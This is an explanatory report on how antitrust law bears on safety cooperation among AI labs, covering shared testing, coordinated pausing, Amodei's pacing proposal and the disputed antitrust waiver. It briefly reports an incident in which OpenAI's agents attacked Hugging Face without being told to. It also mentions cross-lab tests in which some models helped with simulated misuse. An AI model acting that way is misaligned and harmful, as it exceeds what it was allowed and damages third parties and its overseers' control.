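In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint recommendations for deploying them. The companies said providers should prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and work with the people affected. That meant publishing and enforcing rules for users, testing models for harmful behaviour, documenting known weaknesses, and disclosing what they learn about safety and misuse.

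These practices carried little legal risk because the companies published them for anyone to follow and did not restrict when anyone could release a model or how large it could be. They included no inspections or penalties, so they gave each company little new evidence about what the others were doing.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on safety research and good practice for the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who might misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

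Information about weaknesses and threats is close to what the 2014 statement covers. Information about capabilities is riskier to share, especially if a member describes a model before its release. A member could report that a certain training method makes models better at designing pathogens without naming the product it plans to use the method for. The Forum could also withhold individual reports from other members' commercial teams.

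The Forum's membership rules raise another question under Hua and Belfield's analysis. When the Forum was founded, members had to develop and deploy highly capable models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to its work. A group that discusses such models has good reason to admit only companies that have them. But "strong commitment" is vague, and a European authority might want clearer criteria if membership became important for competing.

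OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The labs called the exercise "first-of-its-kind", a description Felstead repeats. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results that August. OpenAI found, for example, that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests for made-up facts. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were often more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse.

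Hua and Belfield would class this as mutual monitoring. It lacked several of the features that usually make monitoring risky, because the models were already available to customers and the results were public. Felstead suggests that the labs may have avoided testing unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators. That is a guess, and labs also have commercial and security reasons to keep rivals away from unfinished products. Testing before release would have been more useful, because a lab can then fix faults before they reach customers.

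### The proposed exemption in the defense bill

In 2026 some senators tried to give labs more certainty through the annual defense bill, which lawmakers often use to carry other measures. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier that year. The proposal is associated with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

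It was apparently more modest than what some AI companies wanted. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption, though an agency can explain where an existing one ends. Mondaq warns against treating an exemption, a safe harbor and official guidance as the same thing. It gives the example of an FTC statement on workers who organise, in which the agency interpreted an exemption that Congress had already created.

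The proposal had not become law by 1 December 2026. When Cooper and Burke (2026) published *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* in mid-October, the full House had passed one version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had produced another. In November the Democrats won control of both chambers from January, and the outgoing Congress had little time left to agree on a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated, mainly because of disputes over military spending and Iran.

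The negotiations were still going on at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties, supported by their leaders in the House, to add restrictions on selling AI chips to China. It is unclear whether the antitrust exemption was still in the bill by then. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new one.

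### Do these arrangements protect the largest labs?

Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that an antitrust exemption would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies might use safety rules to keep competitors out.

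Large labs could set a standard that shuts out smaller competitors without intending to. Suppose a new standard requires $5 million of testing for each model. That is 0.5% of the budget of a lab that spends $1 billion on a model, but half the budget of one that spends $10 million. The large lab may sincerely think the tests are worth the money and still end up with fewer competitors. If only large labs write the standard, they may not notice the problem.

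Hua and Belfield's safeguards would help. Smaller developers could take part in writing the standard, and the labs could share both the requirements and the tools for meeting them. If the large lab gave away its testing software, the small one might pay far less than $5 million. The standard could also require the most expensive tests only for the most capable models, which smaller companies may not be building.

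Even with those measures, members of a forum like the Frontier Model Forum learn about dangers before others do and have more influence when governments ask the industry for advice. The Forum could publish warnings once its members had fixed the fault, and admit independent researchers to its discussions. But small companies would still have less time to attend meetings and fewer experts to send.

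Felstead shares the concern about concentration. He points to the near-monopolies in making advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and he doesn't want AI labs to escape antitrust scrutiny. But he argues that labs working together on safety can still compete on everything else.

Two former antitrust officials doubt that labs need special treatment. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argues that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who headed antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, also under Biden, says that companies don't have to coordinate to make their products safe. He also thinks genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work" (quoted in Mondaq).

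Kanter is probably right about most fault reports and test methods. But his argument doesn't help a lab that fears a private lawsuit, because the lab can win and still spend years and a great deal of money on its defense. An exemption limited to reports of faults and threats would reduce that fear and give the largest labs little chance to use it for anticompetitive agreements. If the exemption also covered release dates, those labs could agree on when to release new products.

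## Could labs agree to slow down together?

A joint slowdown is the hardest kind of safety cooperation to defend under antitrust law, because the safety measure is itself a restriction on competition. Two labs can warn each other about a fault without discussing their release dates, but they can't slow down together without agreeing on those dates. A competition authority could call this an agreement to limit output or hold back innovation, and the labs would struggle to dispute that.

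Lawyers now use the term "pacing agreement" for any agreement among developers to limit how fast they build or release more capable systems. Legal papers from before 2023 barely discuss such agreements. None of the fourteen forms of cooperation that Hua and Belfield examined is a pause by all the leading labs. They came closest when they discussed the Assist Clause and labs that warn each other before a release and then agree to wait. O'Keefe designed his engineers' code not to depend on a pact between companies. Askell and colleagues counted a willingness to delay a release among the precautions labs should take, but didn't analyse whether rivals could lawfully promise each other a delay.

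### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which ties each pause to a failed test. Under their scheme, developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their similar models. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume work only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

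Alaga and Schuett named antitrust law as an important obstacle. They described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead considered how American law might treat each one:

| Version | Why labs pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure; labs promise nothing | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the labs | Considerable; a court might condemn it per se as a limit on output |
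| Mutual auditor | Each lab's own contract with the same auditor | Uncertain; one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the labs are obeying the law |

Every lab can lawfully pause at once, as long as each decides for itself. But a lab that pauses without a promise from its rivals may be the only careful one, which is its worst outcome in the payoff table.

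Separate contracts with one auditor may not protect the labs either. American courts sometimes treat such contracts as a single agreement if each company signs because it expects the others to. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled this way against eight film distributors, which had each accepted a cinema chain's terms knowing that the chain had also written to the others.

Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would at least give the labs an argument for the rule of reason. He also says the auditor might count as a standards body under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees such bodies the rule of reason. But this would do little for the labs, because the Act protects the standards body and not the companies that take part in it.

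Felstead would therefore amend the Act. His exception would let labs limit output if the limit was demonstrably linked to reducing a risk and they had agreed on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. It would apply only after narrowly defined triggers, such as the discovery of a weakness or dangerous ability.

He also sees considerable merit in the Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft bill, which would exempt exchanges of information or assistance meant to reduce the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones. That wording would cover a warning that a model had failed a test, but it is much less clear that it would cover a promise to stop work in response.

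### Three labs and a shared test

Suppose three leading labs, which together have most of the market, agree to hold back any model that fails a shared test. An outside evaluator checks whether each model can break into a copy of a power company's network. Lab A plans to release a model in March, Lab B in April and Lab C in June. Only B's model breaks in and fails the test, and B needs two months to fix it.

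| Agreement | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | March | April | June | None |
| Each lab holds back its own failing models | March | June | June | 2 months |
| Everyone pauses similar models when one fails | March, then off sale for two months | June | August | 6 months |
| Flat six-month delay | September | October | December | 18 months |

A US court would first have to decide whether the per se rule applied. The rule probably would apply to the flat delay, which serves no joint project and holds back two models that would have passed the test. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed pacing agreements in 2026, doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court classified as a naked limit on output.

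The shared test has better prospects because it resembles a safety standard. In 1988 the Supreme Court said that agreeing on a product standard implicitly means agreeing not to make or sell certain products, but that safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and if companies with a stake in the outcome can't bias the procedure. In that case, steel companies had biased the procedure by packing a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote against plastic tubing for electrical wires. They won by 394 votes to 390.

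Labs might be tempted to do something similar. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models meet it. The three labs would be in a stronger position if outside experts wrote the test and set the pass mark before anyone knew which models would fail.

Felstead mentions two other reasons a court might decline to apply the per se rule. The first is that judges may have too little experience with a type of agreement to condemn it automatically, which is true of pacing agreements. The second is that some products can't exist unless competitors agree on something. Football teams, for example, have to agree on how many players each side may field. The second reason helps the labs less, since a lab can sell a chatbot without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

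Under the rule of reason, a business that had waited two months for Lab B's model could show that the three labs dominate the market and delayed a product. The labs would reply that buyers can't judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous. The business could then suggest a less restrictive arrangement, in which the evaluator publishes the results and each lab decides alone what to do about a failure.

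The labs would answer that a lab under pressure from its rivals might release a failing model anyway. This is probably true, but the professional engineers lost in 1978 with a similar argument, that competition makes companies careless. The labs would do better to argue that one serious accident would frighten customers away from every lab, so keeping failing models off the market increases sales in the long run. A court could at least consider this argument, though the labs would need evidence for it.

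The flat delay would probably fail under the rule of reason too, because the shared test is an obvious less restrictive alternative. Coordinated pausing falls between the two. Stopping Lab C's similar model is reasonable if it probably has the same dangerous ability, but keeping Lab A's model off sale after it has passed is harder to justify.

The ranking is roughly the same under European law. Article 101 specifically mentions limits on production and technical development, so the Commission could treat the flat delay as a restriction by object. The labs could not then rely on *Wouters*, and would have to prove that the delay met all four conditions for an exemption.

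The shared test could not qualify for the easy route for voluntary standards, which requires that companies stay free to sell products that don't comply. But it resembles the washing machine agreement that the Commission exempted in 1999, since the labs would give up only their most dangerous models and still compete on everything else. The labs would mainly struggle to prove the benefit, since they have nothing as simple to measure as an electricity bill.

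Both legal systems therefore favour the agreement that holds back the fewest models, which may not be the one that makes the public safest. Tests can detect only the dangers that researchers know how to test for, while a general delay also gives them time to find others.

### Does preventing a catastrophe protect competition?

A defender of the labs could argue that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe protects the market, because no competition would remain if a disaster destroyed the labs or their customers. The defender could also argue that the pause is ancillary to lawful cooperation, because labs are allowed to test models together and testing achieves little if nobody has to act on the results.

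An opponent would answer that courts look at an agreement's effect on output, whatever the companies' motives. If fewer models reach customers, or the same models reach them later, the agreement has done what antitrust law forbids. Holland & Knight cites a 1990 ruling against Washington lawyers who jointly stopped taking cases for poor defendants. The lawyers lost even though they argued that higher fees would give those defendants better representation.

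The ancillary restraints defence is the better of the two, but it works only for some agreements. A promise to hold back models that fail is closely connected to a joint testing programme, but a flat delay isn't, because the labs could run the same tests without the delay.

The argument about protecting the market goes further than the engineers' argument. They claimed that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but didn't claim that it would destroy the market for buildings. A lab could say it was defending future competition, which judges are allowed to consider. But Justice Stevens refused to make an exception for dangerous products, and a judge might see an argument about catastrophe as the same argument with higher stakes.

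Even a sympathetic judge would need numbers to weigh a delay's benefits against its costs. Suppose a six-month delay would cost customers $10 billion, and a catastrophe would destroy a market worth $2 trillion to them. The delay would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least half a percentage point, but nobody can currently show a court whether it would. Gan's estimates, for example, are based on one forecasting group's scenario and vary greatly with his assumptions.

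One of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that if courts let safety excuse a restriction on competition, companies would ask them to count other social and economic goals as well. This concern is a reason for a legislature to make the decision, but it isn't an argument against slowing down.

### The carmakers who agreed not to do better

The German carmakers' case of 2021 is the closest European precedent for an agreement about how good a technology should be. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group were developing systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. The systems could remove more pollution than the law required. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should be able to drive before a refill. This assured each company that the others would not try to clean the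 exhaust better than the law required.

The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or dividing up of customers, so it reduced the fines by 20%.

American carmakers had faced a similar accusation half a century earlier. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest manufacturers and their trade association for conspiring since 1953 to suppress competition over pollution-control equipment. They settled without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the merits.

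These cases can be read as supporting safety cooperation between labs. The carmakers were accused of agreeing to protect the public less than they could have, while the labs would be agreeing to protect it more. In the German case, the Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation raised no concern, including a standard AdBlue tank filler neck and joint work on software. Shared testing tools for AI look much like these.

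But the German case is a bad precedent for labs that want to slow down together, because it shows that the Commission can treat a limit on technical development as a restriction by object even when the companies do not coordinate prices. An agreement not to build models above a certain capability would limit technical development more directly than the carmakers' agreement on tank sizes did. The labs could argue that extra capability, unlike cleaner exhaust, is dangerous, but they would probably have to do so under the exemption, where they carry the burden of proof.

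The cases also suggest how to write the shared test. If the three labs agree that none of them will do more than pass it, they are repeating what the carmakers did. The agreement should set a minimum and leave each lab free to test for longer, use stricter tests or hold back a model that has passed.

Companies can face an antitrust investigation even when they agree to meet stricter standards. In 2019 the Department of Justice investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government planned. The department closed the investigation early in 2020 without bringing a case.

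### What did Amodei ask for?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly asked for permission to coordinate with other labs. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers.

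He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.
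- **Democratic coordination.** Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, so that step needs no agreement between competitors. But Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Holland & Knight quote a footnote that mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

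Holland & Knight describe several forms of coordination. Labs might agree on capability checkpoints, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability must meet set safety requirements before they develop it further or release it. This is close to the shared test. Labs might also limit the computing power they use for training, how they organise training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. These limits would apply whether or not a model had failed a test, so they are more like the flat delay.

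The limits would also be harder to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares them with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the labs might be able to tell the difference, which is one reason Amodei put them first. If they couldn't, the labs would struggle to prove to a court that their agreement had any benefit.

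Accounts of the waiver Amodei wanted differ. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission for labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig reports that AI companies asked for a broad exemption to carry out a coordinated slowdown.

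A waiver for conversations would let the three labs legally discuss what a shared test should measure, or how long a delay would be useful. They would need separate permission to promise each other that they would delay their models.

### Is a waiver unnecessary, or undesirable?

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller. Most of the other replies were critical. Some critics thought labs didn't need a waiver, while others thought it would be wrong to give them one.

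Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks, and that he saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to talk about it. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, adds that he cited the airline industry as a precedent.

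Two days later, Stanley Woodward of the Department of Justice similarly suggested that existing law left room for cooperation on safety. He said the government might update its 2014 statement on cybersecurity to cover AI. He also said no lab had asked for a meeting. Koenig's report that companies had approached federal regulators may refer to a later date or to other officials.

In April, before the dispute began, the department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said it shouldn't be afraid of "nuanced new approaches to a new problem", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He added that it still had to crack down on unlawful collaboration.

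The former officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also thought existing law was enough, and Khan wrote on 14 September that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". But neither was defending a joint slowdown. In Mondaq's reading, Kanter distinguished sharing information about threats, which is lawful, from an exemption that might protect a cartel.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, thought the request was suspicious. Speaking at Georgetown University on 15 September, he said he was giving his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic. He was alarmed that companies wanted new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said, according to The Indian Express.

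Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that if AI really is the most consequential technology in history, a few companies with shared commercial interests can't be allowed to write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the companies to stop claiming that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", in a post that Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own way to structure safety talks.

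Sacks also argued that METR's connections with Anthropic's investors and staff meant it was not independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same complaint, while noting that METR claims to take no money from AI companies. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A plaintiff could easily raise similar objections to the evaluator in the three-lab example, especially if the labs were paying it, though none of this shows that METR or Accenture is biased.

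Lehane and Woodward are probably right that labs can discuss many safety problems without a waiver, and Miller agrees that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Lehane and Woodward's argument doesn't show that labs may lawfully agree to slow down. Mondaq notes that each company can set the pace of its own models, while a coordinated slowdown may raise greater concerns. It is consistent to think that labs don't need a waiver to share warnings and that they shouldn't get one to delay releases.

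The fear of a cartel is reasonable, but whether a slowdown would protect the leading labs depends on who has to join it. Townhall puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right and the gap stays the same, three closed labs that delayed their next models by six months could lose their lead to Meta. A voluntary pact is therefore a poor way to keep competitors out. The risk to competition is greater if the leaders also persuade the government to bind everyone else with rules that suit companies of their size, which is the combination Ferguson objected to.

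This also helps explain why Amodei wanted regulation as well as a waiver. The American Conservative quotes him calling regulation of all the leading American companies the most effective way to pace AI development, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. But he thought legislation would take time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should meanwhile work together voluntarily to set standards.

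Everyone in this dispute had something at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Gomez's company competes with it, and Lehane is a lobbyist. Those interests are a reason to check their arguments, but they don't show whether a particular agreement would protect the public. A waiver limited to models that fail an independent test would give the labs much less room for abuse than one covering the general pace of development.

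### From a waiver to legislation

By November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. In September he had written that the second step of his plan was for companies to coordinate, with support from government. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), restates that step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

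He proposed that a law on frontier AI should have at least five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had also delayed some of its own training. Anthropic needs no waiver for these steps as long as it decides on them alone.

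A compulsory speed limit would remove most of the antitrust problem. This is the version of coordinated pausing that Felstead considered safe. The law would also bind labs that had refused to join a pact, and smaller developers could argue publicly for different rules before Congress voted.

Some people worried about AI's dangers think the plan asks for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, writes that even the standards Anthropic wants other labs to copy are woefully inadequate. He notes that Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules on AI.

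Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted a waiver for a joint slowdown by early December 2026. The Banks–Schiff proposal was narrower and had not become law. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an exemption. One would have accepted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope". The three labs could still describe their shared test to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter.

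## Did the labs cooperate on their own, and was antitrust what held them back?

Antitrust law applies to agreements, so a lab doesn't need a waiver to slow down by itself. The promises that labs made and broke individually therefore give a rough idea of how much competition held them back where the law did not. Askell and colleagues had hoped labs would take more precautions if they expected their rivals to do the same. Leung had expected companies to adopt good practices before governments required them. Both turned out to be partly right between 2023 and 2026.

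### A promise to pause, and its removal

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its precautions to what its models could do. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

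This promise did not depend on what anyone else did. Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require them. That is close to the sequence Leung described, but Anthropic was judging its own influence, and its rivals may have had other reasons to publish their frameworks.

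In May 2025 Anthropic also introduced its third, stricter level of protection, which included filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It reported that it could do this alone at a reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to "a collective action problem", the term Askell and colleagues had used seven years earlier. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive telling TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

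The post gives three reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign intelligence services "currently not possible". The post does not mention antitrust law.

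A company that simply wanted to go faster could have offered the same explanation. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others moved ahead. Its decision is therefore evidence only of what the company expected to lose in a long pause.

### Which promises depend on rivals?

Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

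| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety | Yes, until it does |
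| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first commitment resembles the 2013 race model, in which a leader with a large gap behind it can be careful without being overtaken. The second resembles a stag hunt, since Anthropic will take burdensome precautions if it is confident that the others are taking them too. But it needs strong evidence about *all* of its close competitors, because even if it were 90% sure of each of three rivals, and their behaviour was unrelated, it would be only about 73% sure of all three.

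None of the commitments covers the situation that worried Askell and colleagues most. If Anthropic were level with two other labs and one of them were careless, Anthropic would have no significant lead and not every competitor would be careful, so it has not promised to delay anything in that case. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The appendix containing these commitments was still in the 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

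Other promises don't depend on rivals. Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report on its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than firm commitments. In September it added the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in the IPO prospectus it filed in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own but will do the rest of the pacing plan only if the whole industry does. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

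The figures in the prospectus help explain that warning. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A lab in that position that released nothing for six months would have only older models to sell while its competitors released new ones. Anthropic had also agreed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which it would owe whether or not it was training anything.

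### The pauses of 2026

Labs did stop some of their work that year. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused training models for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

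In September OpenAI paused again. A spokesman quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* said it would not resume training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards in place. The company did not make its pause depend on Google or Anthropic pausing too.

These pauses are evidence that a lab can stop despite competition. They fit fairly well with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leading firm slows down on its own when the danger is high enough. But OpenAI stopped after its own agents had attacked someone. A lab that carries on after such an incident risks lawsuits, the loss of customers and further attacks, so it has a selfish reason to fix the fault. It has much less reason to spend a year waiting for safety research to catch up, because it would bear the whole cost while everyone shared the benefit. No leading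 lab appears to have paused for that reason.

In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that self-interest is enough to make labs correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. The pauses support his argument when a fault is visible. Askell and colleagues were more concerned about faults that buyers can't see until it is too late.

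### Turning to the government

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Anthropic had also blamed competition in February.

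OpenAI went further on 9 September and called for compulsory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The company said it would support a framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that OpenAI was open to a Senate proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, which would require developers of advanced models to adopt safeguards and give the government a role in testing the models.

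But a company can ask for a law like this without giving anything up until it passes, so asking is weaker evidence of willingness to slow down than even a short pause. OpenAI faced a harder test in September, when Florida asked a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesman answered that rules should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". The company could have given that answer because of a real collective action problem or because it would rather wait.

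The closest thing to a joint promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

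Any of the six companies could have adopted those measures alone without legal risk. The accord may still raise trust a little, because each company now knows the others have made the same promises. Its use of an external auditor is also an improvement on the early version of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose members assessed themselves. But nobody outside a company can make it act on the auditor's findings.

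The labs had been working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that they would have to create it without relying on the government to lead.

### Has antitrust law stopped a safety project?

No competition authority appears to have brought a case against a joint safety project by AI labs, and no lab appears to have said publicly that it abandoned a particular project because of antitrust law.

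Companies have said that the law makes cooperation harder. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that "clarity on antitrust regulation would help" with the question of whether and how labs could work together on safety standards. Anthropic was complaining about uncertainty and didn't name anything it would otherwise have done. Amodei's request for a waiver is stronger evidence because he had a specific kind of agreement in mind.

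Some evidence, though, suggests that antitrust law was not the main obstacle. Labs had tested each other's released models, shared warnings through the Frontier Model Forum and held safety talks, all without a waiver. According to Stanley Woodward, none had asked the Department of Justice for a meeting by mid-September.

Anthropic also went ahead with Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses its Mythos model to find security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Members share sensitive technical information and get access to the model, which the public can't use. According to aicentral, ProMarket published an analysis in April 2026 arguing that the arrangement might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. That risk didn't stop the project, but Glasswing deals with cybersecurity, where labs can rely on the agencies' 2014 statement and the 2015 Act, so it is weak evidence of what they would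 risk where the law is less settled.

The absence of enforcement cases is very weak evidence about whether antitrust law held the labs back. Suppose that labs think of ten joint safety projects. The authorities will bring no cases if the labs' lawyers reject all ten, or if the lawyers approve all ten and every project is lawful. Fewer projects go ahead in the first situation, but outsiders can't see the ones that lawyers rejected, because legal advice is confidential.

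Labs do get such advice. OpenAI had a senior antitrust lawyer, Haidee Schwartz, who had worked at the FTC. Bloomberg's *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024) describes her speaking at an event in Washington in April 2024, on the same day that Lina Khan, then head of the FTC, spoke across the street and warned technology companies that "there's no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion". Khan was not talking about safety projects, but a company lawyer who heard her might have advised caution about those too.

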